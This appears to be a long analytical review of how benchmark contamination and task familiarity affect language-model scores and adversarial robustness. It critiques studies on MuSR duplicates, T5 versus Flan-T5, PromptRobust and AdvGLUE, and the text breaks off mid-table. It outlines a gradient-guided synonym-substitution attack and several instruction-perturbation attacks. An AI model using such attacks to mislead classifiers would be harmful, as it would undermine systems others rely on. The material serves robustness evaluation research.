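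Training on text that was merely similar to the test problems had no effect on MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered ZebraLogic scores. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains come from duplication and that being on the same topic isn't enough. The comparison is reasonable for MBPP but weaker for MuSR, because the highest cosine similarity between a MuSR problem and any training text was around 0.4, and the researchers found nothing resembling a MuSR problem. The MuSR result shows that loosely related text doesn't teach a model to solve murder mysteries, but it doesn't show whether closer text, such as detective puzzles in another format, would help.

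### A more realistic dose

Few developers fine-tune a model only on duplicates of one benchmark. To estimate a natural rate, the researchers found that about 40% of the 0.1% of training texts closest to each MBPP question were duplicates, which gives a rate of about 0.04%, or 4 in 10,000. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary instruction-tuning examples with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 seen items. They trained three pretrained models on this mixture and on a clean version without duplicates, for ten passes each.

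| Model | Clean data, unseen items | With semantic duplicates, unseen items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

All three differences are statistically significant, and the agreement across models is the study's best evidence that small amounts of overlap matter. For both Qwen models, exact copies raised scores on unseen items about as much as semantic duplicates did. For Olmo, exact copies gave almost no gain on unseen items, though the difference from semantic duplicates wasn't significant.

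The Olmo result is weaker evidence than it looks. After five passes there was no difference on unseen items, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Measured against the clean model's five-pass score, the gain would be 5.0 points.

"Realistic" also needs some qualification. The rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are short and common, whereas the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. And although each mystery had only four duplicates per 10,000 examples, MuSR mysteries made up 5% of the whole mixture. For the unseen items, which had no duplicates of their own, the 5% is more relevant, because even that small share gave the model a fair amount of practice on similar mysteries.

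### Does the gain reach other benchmarks?

Spiesberger and colleagues call their main pattern *shallow generalization*, meaning that training on duplicates helps with unseen items of the same benchmark but mostly not with related benchmarks. The gain on unseen items is well supported for MuSR, but the claim about related benchmarks depends on control benchmarks that the researchers concede are weak.

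Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%. The test is so hard that a model could get somewhat better at solving mysteries and still have to guess on nearly all of the questions. ARC-Challenge is not too hard for Olmo 3, but it tests school science, and there is little reason to expect training on logic puzzles to help with that. Semantic duplicates also hardly improved scores on ZebraLogic, so there was little gain to transfer.

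HumanEval is the most suitable of the three controls because it tests programming, like MBPP, and the model started well above zero on it. Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than they raised the score on MBPP. With exact copies, the score was 6.1 points lower, which is within the range of chance. This is possibly because several different solutions to a problem teach more about programming than one solution repeated. The training run on Qwen3 also modestly improved the score on TrueDetective. So there was some transfer in the cases where it could most easily have shown up.

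Shallow generalization remains a possible explanation. One would expect a 20-point gain on MuSR with no visible change on TrueDetective, the control, if the model had learned only MuSR's type of puzzle or if the control were too hard to register an improvement. The researchers recommend that evaluators choose a control from the same field on which the model scores well above chance, and their own MuSR experiment would need to be repeated with one. Tests on rewritten versions of the benchmark questions provide separate evidence.

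### Earlier evidence on task contamination

Before these studies, researchers had already suggested that exposure to a task, not only to its test questions, can inflate scores. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) defines the term as the presence of a task's training examples in pretraining data. It focuses on zero-shot and few-shot tests, which are supposed to measure what a model can do with few or no examples of a task.

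One study tested 12 models, the newest from March 2023, on 16 classification datasets. For each model, it compared datasets published before the model's training data was collected with datasets published afterwards. Models were much more likely to beat the *majority baseline*, the score for always giving the most common answer, on the older datasets. On tasks where contamination was impossible, they rarely beat it by a significant margin. To check whether newer datasets were harder, the researchers removed tasks known to be difficult for language models. On the remaining tasks, the scores of models fine-tuned for each task did not correlate with the dataset's age.

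They also searched the Alpaca and Vicuna tuning data by hand for overlap with common tests. Alpaca's data included eight examples of the SST-2 task, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on it. Vicuna's data had none, and Vicuna scored 1.0 point lower than LLaMA. Across both models, scores rose in all five cases where the search found more than one example of the task, but in only four of the 18 cases where it found none.

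That difference is suggestive, but a few examples can hardly explain the size of some of the changes. Alpaca gained 24.2 points on the CREPE dataset, although no examples of it were found in its tuning data. Exposure to one task also did not reliably help with similar tasks. Vicuna had 33 examples of the RTE inference task and gained 10.6 points on RTE, but lost 23.2 on CommitmentBank, which also tests inference. Some of these datasets are small, and learning to answer with a permitted label can also change a score.

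Li and Flanigan acknowledge that comparing dates catches most contamination but also picks up other causes of improvement. In a later study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, newer models did much better than older ones on MMLU and GSM8K, even though nearly all the models came out after both benchmarks and could have seen the questions. The researchers therefore had to look for a cause other than the benchmarks' publication dates. The finding that models rarely beat the majority baseline on uncontaminated tasks is best read as describing models from 2020 to early 2023.

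### Correcting a score instead of discarding it

Developers who know that some test questions got into the training data usually drop those questions or stop using the benchmark. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead estimating what the score would have been without the contamination. The developer deliberately adds some test questions to the training data, each a known number of times, and keeps others out. Since the developer knows which of these questions the model has seen, they can use them to calibrate a statistical test for memorization, then apply that test to the remaining questions.

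The most complete version of the method combines two estimates for each question $i$: the probability $m_i$ that the model saw it in training, and the probability $c_i$ that the model would have answered correctly without having seen it. The second estimate can come from how confidently another language model answers. If $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the question contributes

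$$m_i c_i + (1 - m_i)\, y_i$$

to the corrected score. Suppose the model gets a question right, but there is a 90% chance that it saw the question and only a 40% chance that it would have got it right otherwise. The question then counts for $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.46$ instead of 1.

The researchers tested the correction in simulation, using pairs of 8-billion-parameter models trained identically except that one had also seen test questions. The other model provided the true, uncontaminated score. In simulated MMLU tests with 30% of the questions contaminated, the raw score was typically off by 13.1 points when those questions had been repeated many times in training, and the correction reduced the error to 1.8. With a single repetition, the raw score was off by only 1.8 points, and the correction increased the error slightly to 2.3. The correction was also less effective when the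 contaminated questions were the hardest ones, reducing an error of 29.2 points only to 15.4. A simpler version, which gives less weight to questions the model has probably memorized, needed no more than about ten added questions for calibration.

Spiking requires the developer's cooperation, and the simulations only cover exact copies. A more basic limit for task overlap is that Wei and colleagues treat any improvement on questions the model hasn't seen as legitimate generalization and leave it in the score, so the gain on unseen murder mysteries would remain. Giving all models equal practice addresses that kind of gain by making comparisons between them fairer, but it doesn't estimate what one model could do without the practice.

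### What the model has gained

Overlap can give a model real skill at the benchmark's task without giving it wider skill. After practice on murder mysteries, the model solved puzzles it had never encountered, which clearly shows real skill. Practice at multiple choice also improved results on several benchmarks without visibly adding to what the models knew. The improvement on HumanEval suggests that the skill isn't always narrow, but there is too little evidence to say how often it is.

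These studies all measure accuracy on questions that nobody has altered to mislead the model, so they don't show how overlap affects resistance to attack. A model that gains 20 points on murder mysteries through practice might become either harder or easier to mislead about them.

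## Does the T5 and Flan-T5 comparison show that familiarity makes attacks easier?

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that attacks on film reviews succeeded more often against Flan-T5 than against T5 at four of five model sizes. They suggested that Flan-T5's earlier training on similar data was the cause. Their comparison can't establish this, because they trained both models on film reviews before attacking them, the two models probably differ in more than instruction tuning, and the largest gap depends on a row of figures that the paper prints for both models.

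### The attack

The study mostly compares T5 with two other model families, OPT and Llama, on five classification datasets. It compares T5 with Flan-T5 on only one dataset, IMDB. The researchers downloaded the models from Hugging Face and fine-tuned each on IMDB. To save memory, they stored the weights at 8-bit precision and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

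They then attacked the fine-tuned models by swapping words for near-synonyms. The attack is *white-box*, meaning that the attacker can use the model's internal calculations. For each review it has four steps:

1. Calculate how the model's error would respond to a small change in the vector that represents each word. This gradient, $v$, picks out the influential words and the direction in which to push them.
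2. Choose an influential word and collect possible replacements, discarding any whose vectors are too unlike the original's.
3. Try each replacement and keep the one that moves the text furthest along the gradient. If a replacement changes the text's vector from $e$ to $e'$, it moves the text by $(e'-e)\cdot v / \|v\|$ in that direction.
4. Start again with the altered text, for a set number of rounds.

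In the invented review about the creaking plot, the attack might first replace "creaks" with "groans", then recalculate the gradient before choosing the next word.

### The results

The table gives IMDB results in percent, with T5 first and Flan-T5 second in each pair. The last column is Flan-T5's attack success rate (ASR) minus T5's, in percentage points.

| Size label | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR | Gap in ASR |
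|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60m | 84.8 / 84.5 | 12.6 / 8.8 | 84.9 / 89.7 | +4.8 |
| 220m | 80.1 / 87.8 | 4.4 / 10.0 | 94.6 / 88.6 | −6.0 |
| 770m | 90.5 / 91.4 | 15.4 / 11.7 | 83.1 / 87.3 | +4.2 |
| 3b | 91.5 / 92.3 | 32.6 / 23.3 | 64.4 / 74.9 | +10.5 |
| 11b | 93.5 / 91.2 | 49.0 / 31.0 | 47.5 / 66.0 | +18.5 |

At the four sizes where Flan-T5 had the higher ASR, it also classified fewer of the altered reviews correctly. Its higher ASR therefore wasn't simply the result of starting with more borderline right answers, which can also raise a model's ASR.

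The exception at 220m may be partly a problem with T5. Its clean accuracy was lower at 220m than at 60m, which suggests that the fine-tuning went badly. It is unclear whether a better run would have removed the reversal.

### The proposed explanation

Yang and colleagues point out that Flan-T5's instruction tuning included datasets similar to IMDB. It also included IMDB itself. They hypothesize that the similar datasets gave the model a deeper understanding of such tasks, so that attackers "could more easily pinpoint words in the input that were influential". They don't test this. One could check whether a few words account for more of the gradient in Flan-T5 than in T5.

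The paper also reports the *replacement rate*, which is how much of a review the attack had to alter to change the model's answer. If influential words were easier to find in Flan-T5, the attack should have needed fewer replacements. The rate was lower for Flan-T5 at 60m (8.2% against 9.3%), 770m (11.1% against 11.4%) and 3b (12.6% against 14.1%), but higher at 220m (9.8% against 7.2%) and nearly equal at 11b. This is weak support, because a model that was fragile for any other reason would also change its answer after fewer replacements.

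The replacement rates also raise doubt about whether the attack preserves a review's meaning. IMDB reviews average about 280 words, so a rate of 12.6% means changing about 35 words. The attack checks that each new word's vector is close to the old one's, but words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", can have similar vectors. Some altered reviews may therefore have changed from praise to complaint, and a model would be right to change its answer for those. This would affect both models, though not necessarily equally.

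### A row that appears twice

Yang and colleagues report results for plain T5 on IMDB twice, in their main comparison of model families and in their comparison with Flan-T5. The two sets of figures are identical at the four smaller sizes but differ at 11b. At that size, the main comparison lists plain T5 with a clean accuracy of 91.22%, an accuracy under attack of 30.98%, an ASR of 66.04% and a replacement rate of 13.30%. The comparison with Flan-T5 lists the same four figures for Flan-T5 instead.

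Two different models would hardly match to the last digit on all four measures, so at least one label must be wrong. There are three possibilities:

- The main comparison used Flan-T5's results by mistake, and the gap of 18.5 points is real.
- The two 11b rows in the Flan-T5 comparison are the wrong way round. Flan-T5 would then be the more robust model at this size, by the same 18.5 points.
- Somebody copied T5's results into Flan-T5's row, and the real result for Flan-T5 is missing.

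The pattern across sizes slightly favours the first possibility. As printed in the Flan-T5 comparison, both models become steadily harder to attack from 770m upwards, as bigger models often do. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that a different attack on IMDB had a median success rate of almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model but under 20% against the largest, though it warns that larger size does not guarantee better robustness. However, in the prose of their paper, Yang and colleagues remark on how much accuracy the 11b version of plain T5 lost under attack, which fits the other reading.

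The comparison depends heavily on how the 11b rows are read. As printed, Flan-T5's ASR is 6.4 points higher than T5's on average across the five sizes. If the 11b rows are swapped, it is 1.0 point lower. Without 11b, Flan-T5's ASR is 3.4 points higher on average, and higher at three of the four remaining sizes. The paper circulates in two versions with different layouts, and both contain the repeated row.

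The paper also contains smaller errors. Its example of an attack on IMDB is a restaurant review, labeled "T5-780M", a model size that appears nowhere in its results. For the 11b model on AG News, it reports an ASR of 15.3%, which is one minus accuracy under attack. By the paper's own definition, the ASR should be about 8.1%. Neither error affects the comparison with Flan-T5, but they make it harder to assume that the 11b row is an isolated mistake.

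### Could the gaps be chance?

Yang and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the Flan-T5 comparison, or margins of error. But they ran the 770m version of plain T5 four times, under several settings, to see whether numerical precision or LoRA affected robustness. These runs are near-repeats of one another, and their ASRs range from 81.3% to 83.5%. Flan-T5's ASR of 87.3% is clearly above that range. So the gap at 770m is probably more than random variation between runs, although four runs of one model are limited evidence, and Flan-T5's own results might vary more.

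The paper also doesn't report how many reviews the researchers attacked. Attacking long reviews takes a lot of computation, so experimenters often use a sample. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), for example, uses 1,000 random test examples. With 1,000 reviews, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 3 points at 60m and 770m, treating the two models' results as independent. Gaps of 4.8 and 4.2 points would just exceed it. With 100 reviews, only the doubtful 11b gap would exceed its margin of error.

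The 3b result is therefore the best evidence that Flan-T5 was more fragile. The gap there is 10.5 points, clean accuracy is nearly equal, and neither row has an obvious error. The number of sizes at which Flan-T5 did worse adds little evidence, because if the two models were equally robust and chance decided each comparison, Flan-T5 would still do worse at four or more of the five sizes about 19% of the time.

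### Two models with different histories

Even if Flan-T5 was easier to attack, instruction tuning may not be the reason, because the two models probably differed in other ways too.

T5X's *Models*, a page in the documentation for Google's T5 software, confirms that labelled tasks were part of pretraining for the original T5 but not for T5 1.1. Flan-T5 started from T5 1.1 LM-Adapted, which is T5 1.1 trained for a further 100,000 steps on continuing text.

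Yang and colleagues don't specify which version of T5 they used. Their labels suggest the original, which Microsoft Azure's *t5-base* and *t5-large* model cards list at 220 million and 770 million parameters. But the labels are inconclusive, because the researchers used the same ones for Flan-T5. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists the three smaller Flan-T5 models at 80, 250 and 780 million parameters, so "Flan-T5-60m" is a T5 size attached to a Flan-T5 model. Public descriptions of Flan-T5 make the mix-up easy. Hugging Face's *flan t5 xxl* model card describes the Flan-T5 models only as "based on pretrained T5" and refers to the original paper, although Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* mentions that Flan-T5 includes the improvements of version 1.1.

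If the researchers did use the original T5, the two models had the following training before the attack:

| Stage | T5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text and labelled tasks, including SST-2 | Web text only |
| Further pretraining | None | Practice at continuing text |
| Instruction tuning | None | 1,836 tasks, including IMDB and SST-2 |
| Fine-tuning for the experiment | IMDB | IMDB |

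Both models had then been trained at least twice to judge film reviews. The comparison would mix the effect of extra training on this task with the effects of every other difference.

Those other differences include the network's design. According to T5X, version 1.1 has a different activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), separate weights for reading and producing words, and different proportions in its two largest models. Its developers also turned off *dropout*, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, when they pretrained it. Any of these differences could plausibly affect how well a gradient-based attack works.

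Other results in the same study suggest that such details can matter. When Yang and colleagues gave OPT a classification head, an output layer that chooses between two labels instead of from the whole vocabulary, the ASR on IMDB rose from 23.0% to 31.5% for the smallest model and from 19.2% to 27.4% for the next smallest. These increases are larger than the gap between T5 and Flan-T5 at either 60m or 770m parameters. The effect was much smaller for larger OPT models and slightly reversed at 1.3 billion parameters, so we can't assume it would be the same for T5. Still, changing how a model produces its answer can shift ASR by as much as the differences that Yang and colleagues attribute to familiarity.

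This would be simple to correct, since Google has published T5 1.1 LM-Adapted in all five sizes. Using it instead of the original T5 would remove the difference in network design and leave instruction tuning as the main difference between the models.

### Fine-tuning on the familiar task

Even with the right version of T5, fine-tuning both models on IMDB would make the comparison less informative. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews, and the FLAN 2021 collection allowed up to 30,000 examples per dataset, so Flan-T5 may already have been trained on many of the reviews the researchers later used to fine-tune it. The experiment would then compare a model trained once on IMDB with a model trained on it twice. Fine-tuning makes plain T5 familiar with IMDB too, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of familiarity or miss it entirely.

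According to Hugging Face's *t5 v1 1 xxl* model card, T5 1.1 has had no supervised training and needs fine-tuning before anyone can use it on a task. This was a practical reason to fine-tune it, since an attack can't reveal much about a model that hasn't learned to answer the question.

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) doesn't help either, because it tests Flan-T5 without a plain T5 for comparison. It reports a 0% success rate for two word-substitution attacks on Flan-T5 and describes the model as remarkably resilient. This was the 250-million-parameter version, for which Yang and colleagues report an ASR of 88.6%, but the attacks and datasets were different. One of the datasets was SST-2, whose sentences average about 20 words and give an attacker far less to alter than a full IMDB review. A rate of exactly zero could also mean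 that the attack software didn't work properly with a model that answers in words. In the same study, BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, scored only 48% before the attack. If that was on SST-2, it was no better than guessing, which suggests that not all the models were set up for their tasks. The 0% figure is therefore poor evidence that familiarity protects a model.

### What a control would look like

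To separate familiarity from the general effects of instruction tuning, researchers would need to attack both models on a second kind of task, one that the instruction-tuning data did not contain. They could then calculate a *difference-in-differences*: the change in ASR from instruction tuning on overlapping tasks, minus the change on non-overlapping tasks. If $A$ is ASR,

$$D = (A_{\text{tuned, overlap}} - A_{\text{plain, overlap}}) - (A_{\text{tuned, none}} - A_{\text{plain, none}})$$

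General effects of instruction tuning should change ASR on both kinds of task, so the subtraction removes them. The remainder, $D$, estimates the familiarity effect. The invented figures below show two possible experimental results.

| Scenario | Task | Plain model's ASR | Tuned model's ASR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General effect of tuning | Overlapping | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| | Non-overlapping | 50% | 60% | +10 |
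| Familiarity effect | Overlapping | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| | Non-overlapping | 50% | 52% | +2 |

In the first scenario, $D = 10 - 10 = 0$, so instruction tuning has made the model easier to attack on both kinds of task, and familiarity has no effect. In the second, $D = 10 - 2 = 8$ points, so most of the extra fragility is specific to tasks included in the model's instruction tuning. The two scenarios give the same result on the overlapping task, which is the only part of the table that Yang and colleagues measured for Flan-T5.

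The researchers would have needed a classification task from outside the Flan collection to fill the gap. Their other four datasets wouldn't have worked, because Flan-T5's instruction-tuning data appears to include them all too.

### Choosing the tasks

A difference-in-differences can give a badly wrong answer if the two sets of tasks are too different. Yang and colleagues' results include an unintended example. If their plain T5 is the original release, its pretraining data included labelled examples from SST-2 and MRPC but, as far as is known, none from AG News or DBpedia. OPT can serve as the comparison model without this training, assuming its developers added no such labelled tasks. The figures are ASRs for the two models closest to 3 billion parameters.

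| Dataset | Possible answers | T5-3b | OPT-2.7b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 84.4% | 11.0% | +73.4 |
| MRPC | 2 | 87.4% | 14.0% | +73.4 |
| AG News | 4 | 21.0% | 23.4% | −2.4 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 13.2% | 23.5% | −10.3 |

The average difference is 73.4 points on the overlapping datasets and −6.4 on the others, which makes $D$ about 80 points. Familiarity could explain this very large gap, but so could the number of possible answers. The overlapping datasets are also the ones with two possible answers, and T5 may be much easier to attack than OPT on two-way choices. IMDB doesn't help separate these explanations, because it has two possible answers and T5 had already been trained on film reviews from SST-2. The models also have different architectures, and the researchers had fine-tuned both on each dataset before the attacks.

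A proper test would therefore use several overlapping and several non-overlapping tasks, matched on number of answers and text length. It would also need to avoid tasks where the ASR is already near 100%. On MRPC, for instance, the 60m plain T5 has an ASR of 95.9%, so instruction tuning could raise it by at most 4.1 points.

High ASRs distort the comparison well before they reach 100%. Suppose that instruction tuning multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 1.5 on every task. An ASR of 50% would rise to 60%, but one of 90% would rise only to about 93%. If the overlapping task started at 90% and the other at 50%, $D$ would be about −7 points, and familiarity would seem to protect the model even though it had no effect. Analysing odds instead of percentages would avoid this error, but nobody knows in advance which scale is right, so it is safer to choose tasks on which the plain model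 starts with similar ASRs.

The two-copy experiment described at the start would include this control if the copy without film reviews were trained on another task instead, such as labelling messages as sarcastic or sincere. Both copies would start from T5 1.1 LM-Adapted, and researchers would attack both on both tasks. Each copy would have had the same amount of instruction tuning and would be able to choose between two labels, so neither would need fine-tuning on the task it hadn't seen. If familiarity makes attacks easier, as Yang and colleagues propose, each copy would be easier to mislead on the task it was trained on. If one copy were easier to mislead on both tasks, the cause would have to be something other than familiarity.

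## Are familiar tasks more fragile on other adversarial benchmarks?

Other adversarial benchmarks give little sign that familiar tasks are more fragile. When researchers altered the instructions, Flan-T5 and a second model tuned on Flan data kept more of their scores than most chat models did. On altered film-review sentences, Flan-T5 did nearly as well as GPT-4. But these benchmarks can't measure the effect of familiarity, because Flan-T5 had been trained on nearly every task in them, and because many of the recorded failures were probably answers in the wrong format.

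### Attacks on the instruction

Yang and colleagues altered the film reviews. *PromptRobust*, first released as PromptBench, leaves the review alone and alters the instruction that comes with it. One instruction serves a whole dataset, so the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to instruction $P$ that does the most damage across all the items:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\,[f(P+\delta,\ x),\ y]$$

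Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted changes. The attacks need no access to the model's internal calculations, so they also work on closed models. There are seven of them:

- two that add typing errors, such as "iestructor" for "instructor"
- two that swap words for near-synonyms
- one that adds random strings of ten letters and digits
- one that adds phrases such as "and true is true"
- one that uses instructions written in six other languages and machine-translated into English

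Some of the swaps change the task, such as "calculate the answer" becoming "calculate the address" or "calculate the sum". But five human judges accepted at least 85% of a sample of altered instructions, and leaving out the unacceptable ones made little difference. The average performance drop rate (PDR) for the most damaging attack, a word-swapping method called BERT-Attack, fell from 33% to 31%.

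The table shows each model's average PDR over up to 13 datasets, and its accuracy on two of them with unaltered instructions. The model labeled "UL2" in the results appears in the study's list of models as Flan-UL2, which Google tuned on the Flan data. The study's table of scores with unaltered instructions does not include GPT-4.

| Model | Average PDR | Clean accuracy, SST-2 | Clean accuracy, QNLI |
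|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 8% | 95.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | – | – |
| Flan-T5-large (0.8 billion) | 13% | 94.8% | 85.1% |
| ChatGPT | 18% | 92.9% | 77.5% |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 51% | 90.3% | 14.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 69% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

Flan-T5-large is the smallest model in the table and one of the most robust. The researchers suggest that this may be due to its fine-tuning methods or to memory of the training data, which might let a model answer correctly even when the instruction is damaged. The idea that memory protects a model is nearly the opposite of what Yang and colleagues proposed.

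GPT-4's result isn't comparable with the others. Attacking it directly would have cost too much, so the researchers tested it with instructions designed to mislead ChatGPT. Attacks designed for one model are usually weaker against another. When the researchers tried the instructions that hurt ChatGPT most on Flan-T5-large, its average PDR over the seven attacks was only about 3%, compared with 13% for attacks designed against it. A direct attack on GPT-4 would probably have lowered its score by more than the 8% measured.

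### Answers in the wrong form

We can infer little about familiarity from the low positions of Vicuna and Llama2-chat, because both models did badly even without an attack. Vicuna scored 21% on SST-2, far below chance. It must often have given answers the scoring didn't accept, such as a comment on the film instead of "positive" or "negative". The researchers had dropped three other models for poor clean scores, but two of them did about as well as Vicuna on SST-2.

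The choice of instructions also exaggerates the drop in accuracy for models like Vicuna. For each dataset, the researchers wrote 20 instructions, half of which gave the model a role to play, and tested each with and without three worked examples. They then attacked only the three best instructions in each of these four groups. Vicuna's accuracy on SST-2 had a standard deviation of 15.4 points across instructions, compared with 0.5 for Flan-T5-large. Almost any change to one of Vicuna's best instructions would therefore probably lower its accuracy, even a change not designed to do harm.

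Worked examples, which show a model what an answer should look like, made the attacks much less effective. Averaged over models and datasets, PDR was about 33% without examples and 21% with them.

Even strong models can fail in this way. The same study tested GPT-4 on 148 altered sentences from film reviews. The model judged 94 correctly with an unaltered instruction, but none with instructions altered by BERT-Attack or with the machine-translated instructions. A model that was guessing would be right about half the time, and one that got every sentence wrong would have to recognise the sentiment reliably and report the opposite. More likely, GPT-4 stopped answering in the expected words.

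The Flan models may therefore do well on this benchmark because they were trained on its answer format, whether or not they were trained on its task.

### Comparing tasks within the Flan models

Comparing one model's results across tasks avoids some of these problems, because the model's size and pretraining stay the same. The next table gives PDR by dataset for the two Flan models, with ChatGPT for reference. An asterisk marks unconfirmed overlap.

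| Dataset | Closest overlap with Flan data | Flan-T5-large | Flan-UL2 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | Same dataset | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| QQP (paraphrase) | Same dataset | 9% | 2% | 16% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | Same dataset | 17% | 6% | 22% |
| MNLI (inference) | Same dataset | 8% | 6% | 13% |
| QNLI (inference) | Same dataset | 33% | 5% | 25% |
| RTE (inference) | Same dataset | 8% | 2% | 9% |
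| WNLI (inference) | Same dataset* | 13% | 4% | 14% |
| CoLA (grammar) | Same dataset* | 16% | 13% | 21% |
| SQuAD V2 (reading) | Same dataset | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Same task | 11% | 5% | 14% |
| IWSLT (translation) | Same task | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| UN Multi (translation) | Same task | 13% | 5% | 12% |
| Mathematics | Same task* | 24% | 21% | 33% |

The Flan models were trained on every kind of task in the table, so it can show at most whether training on the dataset itself matters more than training on the same kind of task. For Flan-T5-large, PDR averages 12.6% over the nine datasets in its tuning data and 15.5% over the other four. Mathematics accounts for almost all of the difference, since the second average is 12.7% without it.

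The drop in mathematics is also small in absolute terms. Flan-T5-large initially solved about 14% of the 160 problems, or roughly 23, so a PDR of 24% means about five or six fewer right answers.

Some datasets are easier to disrupt than others, and ChatGPT's results provide a rough baseline for this. Its PDR averages 17.7% on the first nine datasets and 19.0% on the other four. If training on a dataset made a model more fragile on it, the Flan models should compare less well with ChatGPT on the first nine. They compare slightly better there than on the other four, by 1.6 points for Flan-T5-large and 4.5 for Flan-UL2, and leaving out mathematics makes both gaps a little larger. This is weak evidence that familiarity protects a model, or at least doesn't harm it. ChatGPT may have trained on the same datasets, and almost all of the first nine are classification tasks, whereas translation and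 mathematics need longer or freer answers.

QNLI is the one familiar dataset on which Flan-T5-large was clearly fragile. Its PDR of 33% would lower an accuracy of 85% to about 57%, not far above guessing. The amount of training can't explain this. SST-2, QQP, MNLI and QNLI are all large enough to reach FLAN 2021's cap on examples per dataset, yet PDR was between 4% and 9% on all of them except QNLI. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, and PDR there was 8%. Flan-UL2 had also trained on QNLI, and its PDR was 5%, so the weakness seems specific to Flan-T5-large on this dataset.

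### A benchmark aimed at models trained on GLUE

The other main benchmark alters the questions themselves. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five datasets from the GLUE suite: SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. They built the benchmark, usually called AdvGLUE, mainly in these steps:

1. Take questions from GLUE's development sets, which are separate from its training data.
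2. Alter them to fool one of three surrogate models, versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on GLUE.
3. Keep only the alterations that also fool the other two.
4. Discard those that change too much of the text. For word-level attacks, the limit was 15% of the words.
5. Ask people to label the remainder, and keep those whose meaning is still clear.

They also added some questions that people wrote by hand. The human check was necessary because at least four of five annotators agreed on the original answer in only about 10% of the raw examples. This adds to the doubt about whether Yang and colleagues' attack preserved the meaning of the reviews.

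Models trained on GLUE do badly on AdvGLUE. One of the best, ELECTRA-large, averaged 93.2 on GLUE but only 41.7 on AdvGLUE. This drop doesn't by itself show that models are more fragile on familiar tasks, because AdvGLUE's questions were selected for fooling models trained on GLUE, which puts any similar model at a disadvantage. A model that had never trained on GLUE might have other weaknesses that AdvGLUE doesn't test.

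### Flan-T5 on AdvGLUE and ANLI

In their study of ChatGPT, Wang and colleagues tested ten models on AdvGLUE and on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool existing models. ANLI questions have no unaltered version, so the usual attack success rate (ASR) can't be calculated for them. The study's "ASR" appears to be a plain error rate and is treated as one in the table, so lower is better.

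| Test data | Items | Guessing | Flan-T5 | GPT-J | BLOOM | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 50.0% | 40.5% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.9% |
| MNLI | 121 | 66.7% | 48.8% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 32.2% |
| QQP | 78 | 50.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| QNLI | 148 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 34.5% |
| RTE | 81 | 50.0% | 56.8% | 56.8% | 56.8% | 24.7% |
| ANLI | 1,200 | 66.7% | 68.6% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 55.3% |

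GPT-J and BLOOM have identical results in every row, although different groups built them and BLOOM is about 30 times larger. The simplest explanation is that each model gave one fixed answer to every question in a dataset. On ANLI, for example, both answered 402 of 1,200 questions correctly, almost exactly the third expected from always choosing one of three equally common answers. A copying mistake could also explain the match.

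Flan-T5 has the same figures as these two models on QQP, QNLI and RTE. Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so Flan-T5 probably gave constant answers on those datasets too. If so, the alterations did not cause its errors, and the figures don't measure its robustness. Checking this would require the models' individual answers, or at least the number of questions with each label.

It would be surprising if Flan-T5 failed these tasks for lack of ability, because Flan-T5-large scored between 84% and 87% on the ordinary versions of the same three datasets in *PromptRobust*. Perhaps it couldn't handle the wording of the instructions in this study. It is equally surprising that Flan-T5 did no better than guessing on ANLI, which was in its tuning data.

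The study also leaves the model's size unclear. It lists "Flan-T5-L" at 11 billion parameters and defines "L" as "large", but Flan-T5 Large has about 0.8 billion parameters, and the 11-billion version is called XXL.

Flan-T5 clearly did better than guessing on the remaining two datasets, SST-2 and MNLI, both of which were in its tuning data. On SST-2, it misjudged 60 of the 148 film-review sentences, one more than ChatGPT. In *PromptRobust*, GPT-4 got 94 of what appear to be the same 148 sentences right, only six more than Flan-T5. On MNLI, Flan-T5 came third of the ten models, behind ChatGPT and text-davinci-003.

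Wang and colleagues read these results as evidence that instruction tuning helps, which seems right for accuracy on altered text. But without each model's accuracy on the original sentences, we can't tell whether Flan-T5 resisted the alterations or was already good at the task.

### Specialists and general models

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy on both altered and unaltered questions. It compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the best model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard. The table gives average accuracy. Each GPT model's figures are for the instruction that worked best for that model on altered questions.

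| Model | Original questions | AdvGLUE | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
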